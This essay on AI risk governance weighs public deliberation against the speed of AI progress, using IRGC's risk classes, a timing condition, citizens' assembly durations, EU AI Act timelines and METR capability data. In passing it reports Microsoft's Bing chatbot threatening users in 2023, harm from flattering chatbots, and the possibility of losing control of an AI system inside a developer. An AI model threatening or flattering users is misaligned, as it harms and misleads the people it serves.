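# Time pressure and deliberation in the governance of fast-moving AI

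## Ambiguous risks and the case for settling them by discussion

Risk governance is the work of identifying, judging and controlling risks when governments, companies, scientists and citizens' groups each hold part of the knowledge and power needed to do it. Experts can answer some questions about risk with enough data, but other questions divide people over what the data mean or how much danger a society should accept in return for some benefit. For these disputes, some risk specialists recommend deliberation, a collective discussion in which participants give reasons, hear evidence and may change their minds before a decision. Deliberation takes time, and the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems may change so fast that events settle the question of what to allow before a careful discussion of it can finish.

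One detailed version of the recommendation comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit foundation that started in Geneva in 2003, moved to the Swiss university EPFL in 2012 and ran until 2023. Ortwin Renn, a social scientist at the University of Stuttgart, led the work on its framework, first published in 2005. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), an insider history that Renn co-wrote, describes the framework as a generic scheme that agencies are meant to adapt to whatever risk they face.

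### How the framework sorts risks

IRGC (2017), in a revised introduction to the framework, divides handling a risk into stages. People first settle what the problem is and whom it concerns. Scientists then estimate the possible harm, while social scientists find out what different groups fear or hope for. The risk is then judged acceptable, tolerable with safeguards, or intolerable. People choose and carry out measures only after that judgment. IRGC sorts risks into four classes by the state of knowledge about them, to prepare the judgment and work out who should take part in it. Each row of the table adds participants to those in the row above.

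| Class | What makes it hard | Example | Strategy | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Very little; causes and remedies are clear | Car accidents | Routine: pass a law or apply a standard, such as compulsory seat belts | Regulators and industry experts |
| Complex | Many interacting causes | Failures in a large electricity grid | Act on the best scientific models and make the system robust | Outside scientists as well |
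| Uncertain | Missing or poor data | Release of new organisms before a full assessment | Precaution (avoid irreversible steps) and resilience (be able to recover from surprises) | Affected groups as well |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting interpretations and values | Growth hormones for cattle | Discourse: discuss the conflict with everyone who has a stake in it | Civil society as well |

Risks are sorted without regard to the size of the danger. Car accidents kill a great many people, but hardly anyone disputes what causes the deaths or whether seat belts help. A risk can also be very complicated without being ambiguous. In *Inclusive Resilience*, Renn gives the oil platform as an example of a complex risk. It has many interacting parts, but engineers can model most routes to a major accident in advance, so the main question left is how much to spend on protection.

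An ambiguous risk is one over which informed people disagree about what the evidence means or which values should guide the decision, even when they accept the same data. For example, two scientists can agree that an electromagnetic field raises activity in the brain and still disagree over whether this is harm or an ordinary bodily response. Similarly, two people can agree on exactly how much hormone reaches consumers from treated cattle, but disagree over whether cheaper beef is worth the exposure, or whether farmers should treat animals that way at all. Ambiguous risks have their own class mainly because more research narrows uncertainty but may not resolve these disagreements.

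Real risks usually mix the classes, as IRGC acknowledges, and can shift from one to another over time, so organisers are supposed to classify each risk by its dominant characteristic. Deciding which characteristic dominates is a judgment call, and anyone who expects to lose in a broad discussion has a motive to insist that the matter is purely technical.

### The discourse-based strategy

Under the discourse-based strategy, all groups with a stake in an ambiguous risk take part in a structured discussion, aiming for mutual understanding and a tolerable settlement. Renn wants people affected only indirectly to have a chance to contribute, alongside those affected directly. Because a whole country cannot join one discussion, organisers use smaller bodies, such as citizens' juries or consensus conferences, in which lay people question experts and then write recommendations.

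The participants begin with the framing, or what the argument is about. Renn's example is "designer babies". Some critics of human genetic engineering worry about its social risks, but others object to the goal of improving people's performance and would still object if there were no risks. A panel that heard only about risks would miss much of the dispute. Participants also have to agree on what the discussion will cover. Without some agreement on this, Renn sees hardly any chance of a common solution.

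*Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer, 2008) favours combining analysis with deliberation. Analysis uses systematic, repeatable methods to test factual claims, and deliberation considers what the facts imply. Scientists supply most of the analysis, though affected groups sometimes know things that the scientists do not. Participants meet as equals and must justify their claims. The group keeps a position only if it is consistent, fits what is known and does not conflict with widely accepted norms. The group also looks for new options that either leave every side better off or rest on moral views the sides turn out to share.

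Deliberation can succeed without full agreement. Renn and Schweizer call it a major misunderstanding to equate deliberation with the search for consensus. True consensus, in which everyone prefers a new option to the one they came in with, is the exception. In their work on where to put unpopular facilities, they more often saw a "tolerated consensus", in which some people lose out but accept that the plan serves the common good and don't block it. The minimum is a "consensus about dissent", in which the participants still disagree but know why. The discussion then yields a few well-argued packages, and a parliament or agency picks one by ordinary means such as a majority vote. Renn asks for somewhat more than this minimum. He argues that those who think the risk is worth taking and those who do not should come to respect each other's views and build strategies that both can accept.

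Expert knowledge is not enough to settle an ambiguous risk. Renn and Schweizer argue that any decision about a risk requires both knowledge of the likely consequences and criteria for judging which consequences are desirable. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a chemical will make ill but has no special authority to say how many illnesses a cheaper product is worth. In ambiguous cases, people may not accept the experts' facts either, as when the European public distrusted companies' evidence on genetically modified crops.

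A vote without prior discussion has a different defect, which is that it records people's preferences whether or not they are informed. Renn and Schweizer point out that an opinion poll falls short even on a market-like view of politics, where the aim is only to measure what people want, because people should first learn the likely consequences of each option. On the more demanding view they take from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a relevant argument deserves a hearing however few people hold it. A vote also cannot produce an option that is missing from the ballot. The case against voting is weaker than the case against rule by experts, though, since Renn and Schweizer would still hold a vote after the discussion.

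Renn and Schweizer cite studies of this strategy in which participants came to trust one another and the process, provided that the organisers included all the relevant groups, gave them equal chances to speak and tied the forum to a real decision. They add that this holds particularly for local disputes, where people know each other, and that agreement is much harder to reach on broad subjects such as biodiversity. AI is surely closer to biodiversity than to a local dispute over where to put a landfill.

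### Why catastrophic risk from AI belongs in this class

Catastrophic risk from AI is, roughly, the chance that advanced systems cause human extinction or permanently take control away from humanity. Experts' estimates of this risk range from about zero to nearly 100 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, more than 80 percent for the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 20 percent for Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, puts the risk at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. In a larger 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 14.4 percent, with individual answers ranging from about zero to near certainty.

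These estimates are rough. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something else. It lists Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as about 50 percent. Part of the spread therefore comes from people answering different questions, or the same question at different times, but these differences probably don't explain a range from zero to 99 percent.

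A better objection is that the experts may be unequally informed. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many of them had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those least familiar with the field were also the least concerned. If this explained all of the disagreement, the remedy would be to teach experts those concepts, and AI would belong among the uncertain or complex risks rather than the ambiguous ones. But causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and LeCun's view is hard to attribute to unfamiliarity with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes only part of the disagreement to unequal exposure, and describes two camps of experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. These camps seem to be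 interpreting the same systems differently.

Evidence of disagreement about the acceptable response is thinner, and comes more from conduct than from surveys. In March 2025 *The Economics of p(doom)* recorded that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had all mentioned chances of catastrophe of roughly 10 to 25 percent and were continuing development anyway. Someone else with the same estimate could conclude that the work should stop, or that a careful company should develop the technology before a careless one does. The answer also depends on what one thinks the benefits are worth, who may impose a risk on whom, and what rivals would do.

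AI therefore fits the ambiguous class on both counts. Much about AI is also uncertain because the data do not exist yet, so IRGC's scheme supports precaution as well.

### Failures of timing

IRGC acknowledges that discussion can fail. Its introduction lists "deficits", typical ways for each part of the process to go wrong, and several concern time. One is "paralysis by analysis", in which an overly inclusive process ends in inertia or indecision. Another is deliberation that takes place under time pressure or in diluted form. Indecision also appears in the list for evaluation, again with too much inclusion as a possible cause, and in the list for management, where delay or inaction makes matters worse. Renn and Schweizer explain that the more actors, viewpoints and interests a process includes, the harder it is to reach any joint agreement.

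Leaving people out can cause a stall of its own, however. Renn and Schweizer count the avoidance of political paralysis among the *purposes* of participation, and IRGC has a case to match. Companies that wanted to test hydraulic fracturing for shale gas in Germany between 2014 and 2016 underestimated the importance of involving local communities. The communities mobilised and the companies cancelled their plans. (Whether a public shut out of decisions about AI would have a comparable veto is less clear. A drilling site sits in somebody's district; a trained model does not.)

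Against these failures IRGC offers three sorts of help:

- **Matching the breadth of the discussion to the class of risk.** This saves time on trivial risks. For an ambiguous one it is no help at all, because the matching rule calls for the widest participation.
- **Asking about time at the outset.** Assessors should ask how long they have to analyse the risk, and evaluators what constraints of time and budget they face.
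- **Keeping decisions flexible.** Managers should prefer measures that work tolerably in several possible futures and leave room for change, including planned adaptive regulation, in which regulators design a rule from the start to learn from experience and be open to revision. If a decision is easy to revise, the participants have less reason to hold out for a perfect one.

Broad involvement need not be slow. IRGC points to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments signed it in 1987, two years after the chemicals were found to be responsible, and industry, scientists and political groups all took part. The case is encouraging but only partly comparable to AI, because the parties had measurements of the ozone hole, while nobody has an equivalent measurement for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

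IRGC leaves open what to do when the time available turns out to be too short. It sets no deadline for a discussion and does not say who may end one, what happens to the risky activity in the meantime, or what the fallback is if the participants fail to finish. Renn and Schweizer allow a closing vote, which would produce a decision, but somebody would still have to call it.

Governance can fail through *paralysis*, when discussion or precaution prevents any decision, or through *irrelevance*, when a decision comes too late to change the outcome. A process that avoids paralysis can still produce a thoughtful, widely supported decision too late.

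North Sea herring, another of IRGC's cases, illustrates the difference that timing makes. Regulators ignored early signs that stocks were very low, and in 1975 the fishery collapsed. They then closed it, which could help the fish recover but could not undo the collapse. When the warning signs returned in 1995, regulators involved the affected groups and still imposed quotas quickly. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure. These regulators could learn from the earlier collapse, but people deciding about a risk of human extinction will have no comparable experience to draw on.

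## The argument that there is no time to deliberate

The objection that AI moves too fast for the discourse-based strategy runs as follows:

1. AI is changing so fast that a decision about its most serious risks must take effect soon if it is to change the outcome.
2. Broad deliberation over an ambiguous risk takes longer than that, and nobody can shorten it enough, or start it early enough, to finish in time.
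3. Until a decision takes effect, the companies developing AI go on deciding for themselves what to build and release.
4. Therefore, a society that insists on broad deliberation first will leave the decision to the developers.

Governments should skip the discussion and decide only if officials or experts in a hurry would do better than developers left alone, and by enough to make up for whatever the discussion would have contributed. This may be true of some decisions, but it doesn't follow from how fast AI is moving.

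### The timing condition

Whether deliberation can finish in time comes down to one inequality, the timing condition:

s + D ≤ W

Here *s* is the delay before deliberation starts, and *D* is the time from that start until a decision is in force. *W* is the decision window, the time left before events settle the question or make a later decision ineffective. Both *s* and *W* are measured from the same date, such as today. Besides discussion, *D* usually includes the time needed to pass a law and set up a way to enforce it.

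Suppose a government wants a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who hear evidence and make recommendations, to consider whether companies should be allowed to release a certain kind of AI system. The assembly starts in 6 months and takes 8. Parliament then needs 14 months to pass a law, and a regulator needs 8 more to begin enforcing it. (These figures are invented.) So *s* is 6, *D* is 30, and the decision takes effect in month 36. That is a year early if such systems will have spread beyond recall by month 48, but a year late if they will have done so by month 24.

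In these terms, paralysis means that *D* never ends, and irrelevance means that *D* ends only after *W* has run out.

Nobody knows *W*, so one can only estimate the chance that it will be at least as long as *s* + *D*. If the window is equally likely to be 24 or 48 months, the 36-month process above has an even chance of finishing in time. On those assumptions, shortening it to 30 months would not improve that chance, but shortening it to 24 would guarantee that it finishes in time. To judge whether a faster process would help, one therefore has to know whether the window is likely to close during the months it saves.

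The time available to deliberate also differs from one question to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment for governments, points out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after they release it. Any decision about whether to allow the release must therefore come before it. But a legislature can, at almost any time, change its rules on who should pay when an AI system injures someone. The claim that there is no time to deliberate about AI is thus too general to be true or false.

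### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument concerns technology in general. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described a problem that scholars now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change its course cheaply, but they cannot foresee what will need changing. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

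The dilemma limits how far anyone can usefully reduce *s* in the timing condition. Starting today helps only if the participants already know enough to discuss the right thing. The whole of *D* has to fit between the point when people can see roughly what is at stake and the point when the technology is entrenched.

A slow technology can produce Collingridge's dilemma as easily as a fast one, but the *pacing problem* arises only when technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea to Collingridge and to Gary Marchant and colleagues, who published a book on it in 2011. Marchant added that legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, which would mean that *D* is growing while *W* shrinks.

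People who work on AI governance also complain about delay. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, quotes a participant who said that at least five years of discussion had produced no consensus on how to govern AI. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, thought the four to five years spent on an international standard for managing AI risk were far too many. Both complaints are fair, but they concern diplomats and standards committees, so they are not evidence of how long a well-run public deliberation takes.

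Bengio and colleagues describe a related difficulty, the *evidence dilemma*. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns more starkly that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence exists. The report still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and points to harder tests, research on the inner workings of models, and monitoring after release.

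The evidence dilemma is strictly a problem of uncertain risks, but it also makes ambiguous risks harder to handle, because waiting for evidence uses up the time for discussion.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the most radical reason to expect a short window. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. If a hundred years of change fits into ten, a law that takes three years to make arrives after thirty years' worth of change at the old pace, as if a parliament had begun discussing the web in 1995 and passed its first law on it in 2025. This depends on AI taking over research, and on slow work such as laboratory experiments and factory construction not holding up the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should start preparing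 now.

*The closing window for AI governance*, a paper from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, raises the same worry about compressed progress, but also the worry that a law can come too early. It notes that the EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass while the technology moved on. It also suggests that the Act may have been premature, and could tie European institutions to a path that AI doesn't follow.

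In June 2026 Amodei applied the argument to legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in a datacentre. He thought AI was likely to reach that level if existing trends continued for only another year or two. On those figures, *D* is longer than *W* for almost any federal law, with or without public deliberation.

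Amodei also explained why Anthropic had not pressed for strict laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it could not say what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the worst risks. He reported that something similar had happened repeatedly with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where requirements that hardly mattered could take up most of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks were left out. So Anthropic backed disclosure laws in 2025, and by June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. These laws would bind his company, which is a reason to be wary of his account of why they had to wait, but his example from Anthropic's own policy is believable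 because it reflects poorly on the company.

One can build a case against deliberation from these writers' premises, but none of them proposes that governments give up on public discussion. Collingridge wanted technologies that people could correct easily by trial and error, and Amodei describes public concern about AI as democratic accountability working properly.

### Who decides in the meantime

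Good evidence supports the claim that developers decide by default. The United Nations panel found that private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025, and that those companies therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards, access and release. Some leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they choose that level themselves and nobody outside verifies it.

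Several developers faced such a decision in 2025, when they tested new models and could not rule out that they would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies added safeguards and released the models. A reasonable person might have done the same, or might have held the models back until the tests gave a clearer answer. But the companies decided alone how much danger to accept in return for a useful product, a judgment that Renn would give to a broad discussion. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said more generally, in remarks that appear in Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), that governments and the public lose influence over where AI leads for as long as it keeps developing without common rules.

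But this default comes from law and custom, and legislators can change it. New medicines have the opposite default, since a company can't sell a drug until regulators approve it. Amodei says that approval in America or Europe typically takes seven to eight years, and regulators keep control of the drug throughout. An AI model, by contrast, stays in use while people discuss it. Reversing the default would have drawbacks, as it does in medicine for patients who could have used a drug sooner. But delay favours developers only as long as the law lets them proceed without permission.

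### Fast capabilities and slow effects

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the claim that there is little time to deliberate. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, each of which has its own speed limit. Electric generators made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but their use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

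Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate when its maker tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for early warning. Experiences like this make hospitals, banks and courts slow to adopt complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. On that view, a laboratory breakthrough does not by itself close the window for deliberation, and for most questions *W* is decades long.

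The events of 2026 support this much better for the economy than for security. Capabilities jumped, with the best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rising from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026, according to the UN panel. Yet in the spring of 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about safety, accepted that they had been right about jobs so far. American growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent.

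Computer security went differently. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, upset cybersecurity around the world and showed that the most advanced models could help disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such worries in May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They write that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, and that the models anyone can get are at most a few months behind the best ones. For misuse, then, the time to deliberate may run out within months of a capability's first appearance, however long ordinary businesses take to adopt it.

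AI companies are another exception. Amodei reports that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. A developer can use a new model internally without waiting for customers to adopt it or retraining an industry's workers. People could lose control of an AI system inside one of these companies, and slow adoption by hospitals would not prevent that.

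Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of this justifies emergency restrictions, which they believe would gain only a few months. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and by helping schools, hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. Resilience would make a late decision less disastrous, which matters a good deal if late decisions are likely. But it takes laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and they admit that the US government is bad at this.

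One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples weakens the argument against deliberation more than they suggest. People on both sides of the AI debate support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on these measures by May 2026. The two sides already agreed, so a long public discussion of values did not cause the delay.

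Their view is less helpful to anyone who hopes to use the extra time to start deliberating early. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they observe that the popularity of AI companions and some of the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted had not happened. If social effects are this hard to foresee, an assembly that meets too soon may discuss the wrong ones.

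### Urgency as a reason for wider discussion

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz treated urgency as one of the conditions that make wider discussion necessary. They considered problems where facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, the stakes are high and a decision is urgent, and called the kind of inquiry these problems require *post-normal science*. Specialists normally take their time checking each other's work. When a decision can't wait for that, Funtowicz and Ravetz want an "extended peer community", in which the people whom the decision affects also examine the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

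This is a good argument that more participants would improve an urgent decision, but including them doesn't make deliberation any faster. Funtowicz and Ravetz do undermine the premise that a fast decision by a few experts is an acceptable substitute. If the experts can't settle the facts in time, excluding everyone else doesn't give them the knowledge they lack.

A narrow decision may also fail to last. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, noted that the reversal might permanently stall a plan to make developers report on their models and computing power. The order was quick because a president could issue it alone, which also meant that the next president could cancel it alone. A law with broad support would have been harder to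 undo, though a new majority can repeal laws too. A comparison of fast and slow processes should include the time lost if the fast decision is overturned and the work has to begin again.

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different source of delay, the demand for strong evidence before any regulation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, he insisted on an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues also value evidence, but they think the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure get less attention. There is no data on a disaster that has never happened before, just as engineers could learn little from nine successful launches about the flight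 that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

Their remedy differs for two kinds of rule. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for instance by forbidding a certain use. *Process* rules govern how developers go about it, for instance by making them register large models, report incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. Of fifteen such measures, they found only one fully in place in the United States in February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

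If they are right, governments cause part of *s* and *D* themselves, because waiting for proof before collecting information makes the wait longer. Process rules should also be easier to agree on, since people with very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe can all want incident reports. Developers may object that reporting is a first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers that heavier regulation was needed, which seems to me how a democracy should decide.

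A company that gains from delay can use deliberation to stall, since it can ask for another round of consultation as easily as for another study. IRGC's framework would be easy to exploit in this way because it has no deadline and puts nobody in charge of ending the discussion.

### Consensus and advice

The argument's force depends heavily on what the deliberation must produce. If participants must reach consensus before anyone may act, *D* has no upper limit, because any group that prefers the present situation can prolong it by continuing to disagree. Waiting for the experts to agree first would be no quicker. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US regulators, lists the lack of a single body able to form an expert consensus among the field's difficulties. A consensus rule would probably prevent action on a question as disputed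 as the probability of human extinction, at any speed of technical progress.

Deliberation is much less vulnerable when it only has to inform a decision. The organisers can set a closing date in advance. On that date the participants hand over whatever they have, even if it is only what Renn and Schweizer call a "consensus about dissent", and a legislature or agency decides.

The invented example shows how little time deliberation may add. The citizens' assembly took 8 of the 30 months in *D*. Without it, the decision would have taken effect in month 28 instead of month 36, which is still too late for a 24-month window. If officials drafted the law while the assembly met, they could recover some of those 8 months and still have the discussion.

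With a fixed closing date, participants may run out of time before they understand the subject, and politicians can ignore their advice. These are reasons to expect a worse discussion, but they don't support the argument that no useful discussion is possible.

The argument applies in full only when an official already has the legal power to act immediately, for example by blocking a release. Almost all of *D* is then discussion, because no new law is needed, and a few months of discussion may be enough to miss the window. If a new law is needed and no legislature could pass one within the window, the decision would come too late even without discussion.

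### What the five responses change

People who want to keep deliberation and still decide in time have proposed five responses, which address the timing condition in different ways.

| Response | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restriction | Lengthens *W* for one question | Stops a particular activity so that the question stays open during the discussion |
| Scheduled review | Shortens *D* for the first decision | Lets people adopt an imperfect rule sooner because they know when they can revise it |
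| Deliberating in advance | Shortens *s* | Starts the discussion before the capability exists |
| Deliberating faster | Shortens *D* | Reduces the time needed to recruit people, inform them and reach a recommendation |
| Slowing development | Lengthens *W* for many questions at once | Reduces the rate at which the most capable systems improve |

Scheduled review, the least straightforward of these, replaces one large decision with a series of smaller ones, each with its own *s*, *D* and *W*. To address the evidence dilemma, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that institutions act on the best evidence available, state what they don't know, and revise their controls as they learn. Scheduled review relies on nothing irreversible happening before the first review.

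People who deliberate in advance face Collingridge's problem of not knowing what to discuss. Temporary restriction and slowing development, which Amodei himself took up later in 2026, must first be adopted by somebody. That decision also takes time and has to be made while it can still make a difference. A legislature that needs three years to regulate a capability may need just as long to pause it, unless officials already have the power to do so or the few companies at the frontier agree among themselves.

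## How long deliberation takes and how fast AI capabilities change

The government in the invented example took 30 months to go from starting a discussion to enforcing a law, including 8 months for its citizens' assembly. Real laws can easily take that long or much longer. The length of the discussion varies far more, from a weekend to most of a year.

### Time spent in discussion

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, collected 289 cases in which a public authority brought randomly selected people together to deliberate in person for at least a day. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė sorts these cases by format. The table gives averages for four of the formats, using data up to 2020.

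| Format | Cases | People per panel | Days of meetings | First to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 6 | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks |
| Citizens' jury or panel | 115 | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks |
| Consensus conference | 19 | 16 | 4.0 | 2 weeks |
| Deliberative poll | 14 | 226 | 1.6 | Less than a week |

Across all formats, deliberations averaged 3.7 days of meetings spread over 6.6 weeks, according to Chwalisz in the same OECD study. The 47-week figure for citizens' assemblies comes from only six cases, which mostly dealt with electoral systems and constitutions. An event's name also doesn't reliably indicate its length, since the OECD reclassified as juries five events that their organisers had called citizens' assemblies.

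An assembly that lasts 47 weeks may meet on only 19 days, usually at weekends. Between meetings, the organisers find the extra experts and information that members ask for. Organisers could close some of these gaps, but members would then have less time to learn about the subject.

The shorter formats also produce less. A deliberative poll measures how people's opinions change after they hear the arguments, so unlike a jury or consensus conference, it can't produce the new options that Renn and Schweizer hope for. Organisers have used consensus conferences for questions about new technology, so the format's two-week timescale is relevant to AI.

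All these durations are counted from the first meeting. Before then, somebody has to commission the process, prepare balanced evidence and recruit the members. Česnulaitytė describes a common method in which organisers post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations, then hold a second draw among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population. The time this work takes is part of *s*, the delay before deliberation starts.

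### From a recommendation to a law in force

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 is a well-documented case of a national assembly that led to a change in the law. Its 100 members considered five subjects, starting with the constitution's near-total ban on abortion.

| Step | Period | Approximate months |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament approves the assembly; organisers recruit members and prepare | July to November 2016 | 4½ |
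| Members hear evidence on abortion and vote, over five weekends | November 2016 to April 2017 | 5 |
| The chair completes the report | April to June 2017 | 2 |
| A parliamentary committee examines the recommendations | July to December 2017 | 6 |
| The government prepares and holds a referendum, which removes the ban | January to May 2018 | 5 |
| Courts dismiss challenges, parliament passes a new law and services begin | June 2018 to January 2019 | 7 |

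In the timing condition, *s* was about four and a half months and *D* was about 25 months. The citizens' discussion took 5 of the 25 months. If the government had skipped it and kept everything else, the law would still have taken well over a year and a half. Without the assembly, there might have been no law at all, since Česnulaitytė notes that the government set it up to deal with a dispute that politicians had left unresolved for years. A country that can change its rules without a referendum could move faster than Ireland did.

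The European Union's AI Act took much longer, even though it involved no citizens' assembly. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force about 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. Most of its obligations took effect later. The first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, applied from that August.

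The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess loans, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). Parliament and ministers adopted the postponement in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as toys and lifts.

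For stand-alone high-risk systems, *D* is now about 79 months, counting from the proposal. Slightly more than half of that comes after the Act entered into force. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began, but these weren't ready. A faster original debate would not have produced the standards.

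The amendment shows that the same institutions can act faster. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of changes to the Act, and it took eight months from proposal to entry into force. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the date the bans take effect, just over a year after the Commission proposed the package. But hardly anyone defends such material, and a narrow ban is easier to draft than rules for every employer and bank in Europe.

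### Measurements of AI progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and act over many steps, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's *50 percent time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. METR expects an agent with a two-hour horizon to complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

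METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR hires start without knowing the project, so a "two-hour task" would take a new recruit two hours and an experienced employee probably less.

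In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. By May 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), introduced much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

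In March 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help 23 percent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they completed 46 percent, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The overall success rate can double at most once more, to 92 percent, and it covers only the work that researchers choose to hand over. In September, in an earlier post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

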